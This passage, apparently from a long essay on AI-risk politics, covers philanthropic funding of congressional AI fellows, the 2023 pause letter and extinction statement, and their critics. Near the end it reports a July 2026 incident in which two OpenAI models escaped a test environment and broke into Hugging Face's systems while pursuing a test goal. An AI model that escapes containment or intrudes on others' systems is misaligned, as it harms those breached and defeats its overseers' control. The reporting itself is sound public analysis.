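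Politico reported that by October 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just joined Josh Hawley in proposing AI licensing. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs from inside Schumer's closed forum that September showed at least two of the fellows.

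Some of these placements had little to do with AI law. Young's office said its fellow worked on biotechnology and had limited involvement in AI policy. A Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow, whom it later hired, had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

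### Lawful pay and conflicts of interest

A private organisation can pay people who help write laws. Politico cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government. The House has its own rule, described in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). Private money must not pay for official business, but an office may accept a fellow paid by someone else if the programme is mainly educational and gives no undue advantage to special interests. The member should not give the fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor, even indirectly.

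Nobody enforces the ethics rules for congressional fellows very strictly. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* that some fellows had worked on issues directly related to the private groups paying them. It complained in *Congress Amend House Rules on Congressional Fellows* that the House, unlike the Senate, does not make fellows disclose who pays them and how much.

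POGO's Tim Stretton told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He said the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress and called this a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the source of the money. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy aides through a supposedly independent foundation.

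Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices and that the fellows disagreed about existential risk. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, and had funded many groups that did not share its concerns. He said it was misguided to think that Open Philanthropy or its funders were after money. Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic, promised to put any returns back into philanthropy.

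Stretton overstated the charge against the industry, because no AI company paid Horizon's fellows. His general principle does apply to Open Philanthropy, which plainly had views on AI policy. But it would also apply to most foundations that pay for fellows, including those that care about bias and privacy, and banning them all would leave Congress with fewer experts. Skaggs's demand for disclosure is easier to defend. When Politico asked what share of Horizon's income still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, a large sum for an organisation that had spent $2.66 million in its first independent year.

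Both organisations also denied choosing fellows for their beliefs. In a document updated in August 2022 and found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also promised ideological diversity and said candidates did not need any particular worldview. Selecting people for an interest in catastrophe probably produces a group that worries about it more than average, even with no test of opinion, but it does not produce uniform opinions. One fellow in the first group went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, and Zwetsloot cited auditing AI tools for equity as an example of fellows' work. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

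### The licensing proposal at RAND

Politico's best evidence of someone trying to change the law was an email from Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government. On 19 April 2023 he emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by Pierre Omidyar of eBay, a detailed plan for licensing to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Four weeks later, Sam Altman proposed licensing to the Senate.

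RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted secrecy because the plan was not final. He said that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict rules stopped any funder from influencing its analysis. Politico pointed out that RAND had received $5.5 million that same month. Politico described the gift as funding for research on existential risk, but Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* gives the purpose as a training programme and a research fund on technology and security. The plan was also probably older than the gift, since 40 people had already seen it by 19 April. The money may still have gone to RAND because people there held such views. Most political philanthropy works this way, with donors looking for people who already agree with them and helping them do more.

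In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about AI and biological threats. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, but Congress has never passed a licensing law.

Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who had attended Schumer's forum, objected that only a few companies could cope with licences, so the rule would entrench them. Levine answered that licences for frontier models would burden only the richest companies, not start-ups. Who is right depends on where the law sets the threshold for needing a licence and whether that threshold changes as computing gets cheaper. The companies expected to benefit also disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it that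 June because it looked like picking winners.

### Matheny's advice

Matheny (2017) encouraged effective altruists to go into government in a talk he gave while directing IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He said they should be picking the "low-hanging fruit within government positions", and that people in fairly junior posts could have incredible influence. He said those who preferred to stay outside government could work for think tanks or government contractors. He later founded CSET, served in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022, and took over RAND.

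Fox News brought up the talk again in September 2025. An anonymous former Defense Department official told the network that Matheny had been "very deliberate about inserting personnel who share his AI-doomerism worldview" in and around government ever since. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny wanted talented young people to enter public service and thought a wide range of views was essential. The spokesperson also said that RAND did not approach AI as an existential threat.

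Matheny's career closely follows his advice, and Open Philanthropy trusted him enough to let him decide how to spend the RAND gifts. In 2019 it said it would reconsider its support for CSET if he left. But the organisers published a transcript of the talk, and joining the government to promote a cause is ordinary. Suresh Venkatasubramanian did much the same for algorithmic fairness when he helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He told Politico that Open Philanthropy was using the "same playbook" as Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had also paid for technology experts across Washington.

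### More money than the other side?

Spending alone probably does not explain what Congress worried about, because technology companies far outspent the funders of the first fellows. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is 24 times the cost of the first fellows, and about two and a half years of lobbying at that rate would equal all the grants in the table. The comparison is loose, since those companies also lobbied on tax, competition and privacy. Fellows also have closer access than lobbyists, who have to ask for meetings, because they work for the senator in the office every day.

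Companies soon paid for fellows too. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive advising OpenAI, suggested an AI fellowship to the American Association for the Advancement of Science over dinner that July. By October, six fellows were working in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money, and Horizon added $150,000. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took one of the six. They seem to have wanted AI expertise from whoever would pay for it, so it is hard to credit the fellows with the senators' interest in AI, which probably came first.

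Donors also paid for work on present harms. In 2017, the year of the OpenAI grant, the Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others set up a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Timnit Gebru started a research institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, had pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. That is more than the total of all the sums in the table, but it came too late to affect that year's debate. The AI ethics community also relied on university posts and public research grants, which a comparison of donors leaves out.

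Raji thought organisation mattered as well as money. Civil rights groups had held their own briefing on Capitol Hill in late September, with Senator Cory Booker, but she said the effective altruists were "much more coordinated". The foundations' approach to fellowships may help explain the difference. Ford and Knight were funding TechCongress, which had placed nearly 100 fellows in Congress since 2016, more than Horizon had placed anywhere by then. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that he regarded an applicant who wanted to work only on AI as a red flag. Open Philanthropy had been looking for such people since 2021, so it had some ready when senators suddenly wanted AI specialists in 2023.

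### Why 2023, and why so few people mattered

Philanthropic money cannot by itself explain when existential risk came to lead the debate. Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants in 2015 and by early 2019 had promised $85 million to OpenAI and CSET alone, yet the AI blueprint that the White House published in October 2022 was still about discrimination and privacy. The next month the FTX Future Fund collapsed, and the community lost one of its richest donors just before governments began to listen to it.

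Open Philanthropy's reasoning from 2017 and 2019 explains the delay better. It was paying for people and institutions that could respond if AI started to advance quickly, and until that happened they had few officials to persuade. The money explains much more about who answered politicians' questions in 2023 than about why politicians were alarmed. They would probably have become alarmed without the grants, because anyone could try ChatGPT and Hinton's resignation from Google didn't depend on foundation funding. But they would have found fewer people with detailed proposals and might have asked for different remedies.

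Congress had few experts of its own. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members technical advice, and staff budgets later tightened. Moore told Bordelon that when he was a congressional aide a decade earlier, he could find nobody in the building who understood a cybersecurity bill. He took his questions to a big technology company instead, which made him deeply uncomfortable. Demand for outside experts was strong well before ChatGPT. In 2019, by Open Philanthropy's account, 100 offices were interested in 30 congressional fellows from the science association, and a year later each TechCongress fellow received seven offers. Founders Pledge recommends giving to Horizon, and its evaluation for donors, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, puts the share of new AI PhDs who enter government below 1 percent.

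A few dozen salaries can have a large effect in such a place. Venkatasubramanian worried that Congress would give AI only one burst of attention, and that whoever was present at the time would decide how to use it. Zwetsloot said that government needed permanent experts, partly so that company lobbyists would not overpower it, and hoped that programmes like his would become unnecessary. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Bordelon that fellows usually leave within a year or two, before Congress can build up lasting knowledge.

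Key lawmakers had softened their warnings by 2024, despite the fellows' presence. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* attributes the change to a campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had been "freaked out" by frontier AI the year before, was no longer convinced that Congress had to crack down on it.

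### Funding in 2026

The network that Politico described has since grown. Founders Pledge counts more than 50 Horizon fellows, and the Washington Examiner found nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Coefficient Giving no longer runs a fellowship itself, according to an editor's note on Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*. Industry has increased its own spending. Quartz reported that technology and AI companies, including Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI, spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025. In early 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that AI companies were still spending far less than the five technology giants.

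Much larger donations may be coming from inside the AI companies. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In *The Flood*, a 2026 essay on American AI politics, Leicht expects many employees of frontier companies to become very rich when their employers go public, and some of them to spend the money on AI safety policy. How much they give will depend on share prices, and therefore on the success of the companies whose products worry them. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has announced an initial commitment of $25 billion, divided between health and what it calls AI resilience, which could include much besides existential risk.

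Leicht doubts that the field can use so much money well. Only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington have the staff and connections to spend it, and he thinks most of them follow the same strategy. His example is a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have put strong state rules on frontier AI into federal law and overridden many other state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the bill, so he is not a neutral judge. But donors who agree with him would have trouble finding an established group to fund. A sudden, large increase in funding for the few groups that exist would also invite more criticism from technology investors and politicians on the American right, who already attack this funding.

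## What did ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023 change?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month FTX went bankrupt. Software developers had been able to pay to use a closely related model since 2020, but few politicians had noticed. ChatGPT was free, and anyone could type a question in ordinary English and get an answer in seconds. Sam Altman announced a million users within a week, and analysts estimated 100 million by the end of January.

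Before ChatGPT, officials who wanted to know what AI could do had to rely on somebody's briefing. Now they could give ChatGPT a writing task and judge the result themselves. In January 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, had it draft a resolution on AI, which he introduced in the House. In February Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, spent two hours talking with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. He published the transcript, in which the chatbot declared its love for him and advised him to leave his wife.

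OpenAI released GPT-4 fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. It reported that GPT-4 scored among the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where the earlier model had scored among the bottom tenth. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, but many people went by the release dates and took the improvement as fifteen weeks of progress. This made the technology seem to move faster than it did.

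The two systems supported only the part of the argument about ability. Neither had escaped anyone's control, and whether a capable machine would pursue bad aims or resist correction remained open. But the White House's reason for setting superintelligence aside in 2016 had also been about ability. It judged that general AI was at least decades away, and an official who had tried both systems could reasonably start to doubt that.

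The companies were also now competing openly. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that "a race starts today", and a manager at Google declared a "Code Red" (Struckman and Kupiec, *Why They're Worried*, 2023). The first worries about ChatGPT were mostly about cheating at school, jobs and false information. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service on 31 March 2023 over privacy. ChatGPT got politicians asking about AI but left open which danger they should put first, and several groups tried to persuade them that spring.

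### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but became news about a week later, after someone broke the embargo on social media. The institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm.

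People with quite different worries could sign the letter, because its four rhetorical questions range from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of our civilization. It does not use the word "extinction". It also uses OpenAI's own words against the company, which had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of computing power. The letter's response is "We agree. That point is now."

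Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the open letter after consulting Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The signatories included Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, presented the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition as precedents. In these 1945 documents, scientists from the atomic bomb project asked the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They are good precedents for scientists speaking up, but they did not stop the government from dropping the bombs.

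Pranksters added people who had never signed to the letter's list of names, including LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began checking each new name, and it now counts 31,810 signatures. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 in spring 2023, but that figure probably included many signatures that had not been checked.

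No laboratory paused. Fortune (2023) reported on the first day that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. Altman later complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The letter had not proposed a threshold, but the institute had already written in its FAQs that the amount of computation used in training is a fair measure of a model's power, so a pause could apply above a certain amount. That was a workable answer, and President Biden's executive order that October used such a threshold.

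### The researchers it cited

The letter cited twelve works to support its opening claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". One was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that large language models string likely words together without understanding them and absorb the prejudices in the text they learn from. The four replied on 31 March through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

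They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine for what its makers did. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted people already affected, such as artists, gig workers and migrants subject to automated border controls, to have a say. Finally, they pointed out that a footnote in the letter lists eugenics among the technologies that society has paused because of "potentially catastrophic effects", even though eugenics did actual harm.

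Critics who claimed that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms went too far. It raises concerns about propaganda and jobs, proposes liability, and objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But it leaves out the workers who filter toxic text and the artists whose work the companies used without payment.

Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The institute had also cited a 2022 paper by Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut on existing AI as an existential risk factor. She also objected, saying that AI did not need human-level intelligence to make such risks worse.

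Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that a citation meant only that the cited researcher endorsed that sentence. This defence fails for both papers, because the sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence. *Stochastic Parrots* denies that language models have such intelligence, and Dori-Hacohen's argument does not depend on it. The institute used research on present systems to support a claim about a different kind of system.

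Musk's name raised a different suspicion. PC Gamer reported that his foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and called it the largest listed donor, though Vitalik Buterin's gift that year was worth more than a hundred times as much. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that it was "hilarious" to think Musk was trying to slow down a competitor. In April reporters discovered that Musk had registered an AI company two weeks before the letter's date. The registration is some evidence of Musk's motives, but very little evidence of the other signatories' motives.

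### "Sci-fi" dangers and real ones

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the most detailed criticism of the letter, AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that AI posed major risks in misinformation, work and safety, but thought the letter had picked a speculative version of each risk.

The letter warned that machines could flood the public with propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that the hard part of propaganda is getting people to see it, not writing it. They worried more about ordinary users believing fluent wrong answers, and pointed to the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted by an automated tool. They expected AI to shift power from workers to companies rather than abolish all jobs. The letter also warned of the loss of civilization, while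 Kapoor and Narayanan feared that hackers would take over AI assistants to steal personal data or spread worms across the internet.

They called the letter an example of *criti-hype*, criticism that repeats a company's sales pitch by treating its product as more powerful than it is. They also thought a pause could not contain the technology. A four-gigabyte compressed version of a Meta model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 laptop. They argued that product safety and consumer protection law would suit AI better than the controls used for nuclear weapons.

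They were right that a pause would not help people whom existing products had already harmed. The laptop example is weaker, because the institute wanted to stop only training runs larger than GPT-4's, which very few companies could afford. A government could limit those runs without restricting existing models.

### Why people signed

Both supporters and critics tended to treat the signatories as a bloc. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories to ask for their own views. They started with the first hundred who had public addresses and added nearly everyone connected to MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

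Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe, and one had not read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the main signatories would give the letter public impact.

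The signatories shared a feeling that the companies were moving too fast. Some wanted to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down. Others wanted to influence governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." The signatories described much the same harms as the letter's critics did, including misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and concentrated power.

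This was coursework, and only about a quarter of the people contacted replied. Those with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. It is still strong evidence against treating the signatures as tens of thousands of endorsements of the view that AI might kill everyone, and against dismissing the signatories as longtermists. It also lets critics make a better complaint than their original one, by pointing out that people who mainly worried about present harms signed a letter that reporters then covered as a warning about runaway machines.

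### Yudkowsky in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. TIME published his reply, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, on 29 March. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He proposed that states shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and limit the computing power used for training, lowering the limit as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the participating states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

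Yudkowsky wrote that people who heard of the danger for the first time sometimes told his friends that perhaps nobody should build such a thing. He was so blunt because he thought anyone that sensible deserved an honest account of what stopping it would take. His proposal follows if one accepts his premise that everyone will otherwise die, but for someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 or 20 percent, risking nuclear war to prevent it is a terrible choice.

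Effective altruists argued about the article on their own forum. One commenter expected it to fail and to damage the field's credibility with people who wanted to use AI for good. Another thought that extreme demands raise support for moderate ones. A third showed the article to four friends outside the movement. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill anybody, but still favoured slowing down drastically because experts took the possibility seriously.

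The next day, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the pause letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre said the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed a number of the challenges in the letter, and that a comprehensive process was under way. The reporter then read out Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, who said "Thank you for the drama" and took the next question.

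Four months after ChatGPT came out, the White House was still answering a warning about loss of control with a document about discrimination and privacy. Others took the letter more seriously. The institute reported that UNESCO had used the letter to press countries to adopt its existing ethics principles. In the same week, another nonprofit asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT. In April, about a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act replied that they shared some of the letter's concerns and asked for a summit of world leaders.

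### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton's departure, which became public on 1 May, was harder to laugh at. He was 75, had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, when most of his colleagues thought they were a dead end, and had trained several of the people who now ran AI research. He didn't organise a petition or propose a law. He told the New York Times that he had once expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or more, but now thought it would happen sooner. One of his reasons was that many copies of the same model can immediately share what each has learned, which human brains can't do.

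Hinton had not signed the pause letter. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, explains that he had avoided criticising any company while Google employed him. Leaving a job to speak is more convincing than a signature, because the speaker gives something up and seems to have nothing to gain. Hinton was also casting doubt on his own life's work. He was an authority on how neural networks learn, but he had no special knowledge of how institutions would respond to such systems, and predictions of catastrophe depend on that as well.

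The heads of several AI companies met Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris three days after Hinton's announcement, too soon for it to have prompted the meeting, and Altman testified to the Senate on 16 May. Hinton's influence on officials is hard to separate from that of the month's other events, and his clearest contribution was to the next warning.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a "global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, shared the text with a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, before it circulated among the laboratories. More than 350 people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.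 The center checked every name by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and so avoided the forged signatures that had embarrassed the institute.

The statement doesn't call for any specific action. Hendrycks told Roose that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message", and told Fortune that people might object to small details. That was a reasonable lesson from the pause letter, whose signatories disagreed with much of it. Meyer, more cynically, thought the lack of detail had helped attract executives like Altman, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting their options. Both explanations may be true. The heads of the three companies signed the statement, which didn't require them to stop any work, but had not signed the letter calling for a six-month pause.

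Other signatories had no product to sell. Bill McKibben, one of America's best-known climate campaigners, signed even though the statement might have drawn attention away from his own cause. He told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and that he hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

The most careful reply came out the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they thought the danger depended on some further scientific advance, as Lazar and colleagues suspected, then harms already under way should come first. Lazar and colleagues added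 that people using AI could do most of what a rogue AI might do, and sooner. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building such systems at all, a question few of the signatories had raised.

Their dilemma leaves out people who think that the danger is ten or fifteen years away and that treaties, tests and regulators take about as long to build. McKibben made the same point about the climate. An executive could also argue that closing one company would only give a rival the lead, though this excuses almost anything if every company says it. Lazar and colleagues were more convincing when they argued that raising the alarm does not establish what to do, and that institutions able to handle present harms would be better placed to deal with later ones.

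Some critics saw the warnings as an attempt to influence the law. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Bryson's charge that the statement was "openly regulatory interference", and reports Whittaker's point that some of the main signatories had the power to pause AI themselves. The paper applies Whittaker's point to both letters, though it fits only the second well. It also mentions a survey by the effective altruist group Rethink, in which 59 percent of 2,407 Americans supported such warnings.

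Lazar and colleagues noted on the day the statement appeared that Downing Street had already invoked the risk of extinction and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. The statement gave officials something safe to repeat. A minister who raised the danger in March risked looking foolish, but in June she could quote a sentence signed by three company heads and three winners of the Turing Award. The British government announced its summit eight days after the statement came out, and in September Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement to the European Parliament.

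### How a list of names persuades

In *Statement on AI Extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, the organisers said they hoped to bring existential risk further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming eccentric. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* adds that the statement is also meant to create common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody else knows it, and so on.

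Researchers who worry about AI but think few colleagues agree may stay silent for fear of looking like cranks, and their silence confirms the others' belief that few are worried. Telling each of them privately that most colleagues agree would help only partly, since none would know whether the others had been told. A public list of names shows everyone that many colleagues are worried and that the others can see this too. Hendrycks described much the same problem to Roose, saying that people in AI thought there were only a handful of "doomers" while many expressed concern in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

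The list of signatories also lets people rely on names instead of judging the argument themselves. Few reporters or ministers can assess a paper on alignment, but they all know what a Turing Award is, and a short sentence that names pandemics and nuclear war fits into a headline. Relying on signatures is efficient but easy to misuse, because agreement among signatories who learned from the same books and forums is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

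AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* quotes another complaint that letters by industry leaders are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Most of the famous signatories of both 2023 documents were computer scientists and executives. Bender and Gebru had published a paper warning about language models two years before the pause letter, and the letter's organisers cited it without consulting them.

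The Future of Life Institute had collected eminent signatures for similar letters in 2015 and 2017, some of them from the same people, but no head of government called a summit. ChatGPT gave the 2023 letters an audience that had used the technology, which the earlier letters lacked. It is harder to test what ChatGPT would have done without the letters, but the White House briefing suggests that it would still have produced a large debate about the subjects already in the Blueprint.

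### The superintelligence statement of 2025

The Future of Life Institute tried again in the autumn of 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The statement collected 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter. Signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

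The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement. They had not signed the pause letter either, which suggests that company leaders will endorse a warning about AI much more readily than a limit on their own work. The wider public was less reluctant. But like the warnings of 2023, the statement concerned something that no AI system had yet done outside an experiment.

### After the July 2026 incident

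In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI believed the models were looking for solutions to the test they were taking.

The incident was far from a catastrophe, and the models were running with some of their usual refusals reduced. But they had pursued a narrow goal through barriers that people had put in their way, as proponents of the old argument had predicted. Kapoor and Narayanan had presented security failures as the real risk and loss of control as the speculative one, but this incident involved both.

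About a week later, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" such work. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*. Signatories included Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist), and senior people at Meta and Google DeepMind.

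The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, explained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* why so many people could sign it. The letter asked for the means to slow down later, without saying that anyone should slow down now. It said "pace" instead of "pause" and did not spell out the existential danger. The signatories still disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also signed the extinction statement, wrote that the letter helped to "establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The Center for AI Safety had given the same purpose for that statement in 2023.

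The statement does not mention Hugging Face, and its organisers had probably begun collecting names before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident may have helped the statement's reception more than it shaped the text. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing. Altman, who had criticised the pause letter, said after the incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

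Government policy had also changed since 2023, when a press secretary could answer such a warning by pointing to a non-binding blueprint. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time of this warning, the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of one of its own after officials examined what it could do.

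That September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on the early stages of model training there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". Unlike Hinton, who could speak as one of the field's founders, Coxon was little known outside the companies, and his warning was worth hearing because of what he had seen at work. He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and had signed the July letter, according to Newsit's *Σάλος με παραίτηση ερευνητή από την Anthropic* (2026). He thought the company's efforts were sincere, but had concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

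Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Outsiders cannot check what he heard in private. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon had some hope that incidents like the one in July might bring more regulation, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He was pessimistic about slowing the race between the United States and China.

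## How did the framing enter government in London, Washington and Brussels?

On 29 March 2023, the day TIME published Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt, the UK government published a white paper on regulating AI. Ministers wanted existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including fairness and transparency, in their own fields, and planned no new law at first. They illustrated the plan with hypothetical companies, such as a recruitment firm whose software might discriminate when shortlisting job applicants.

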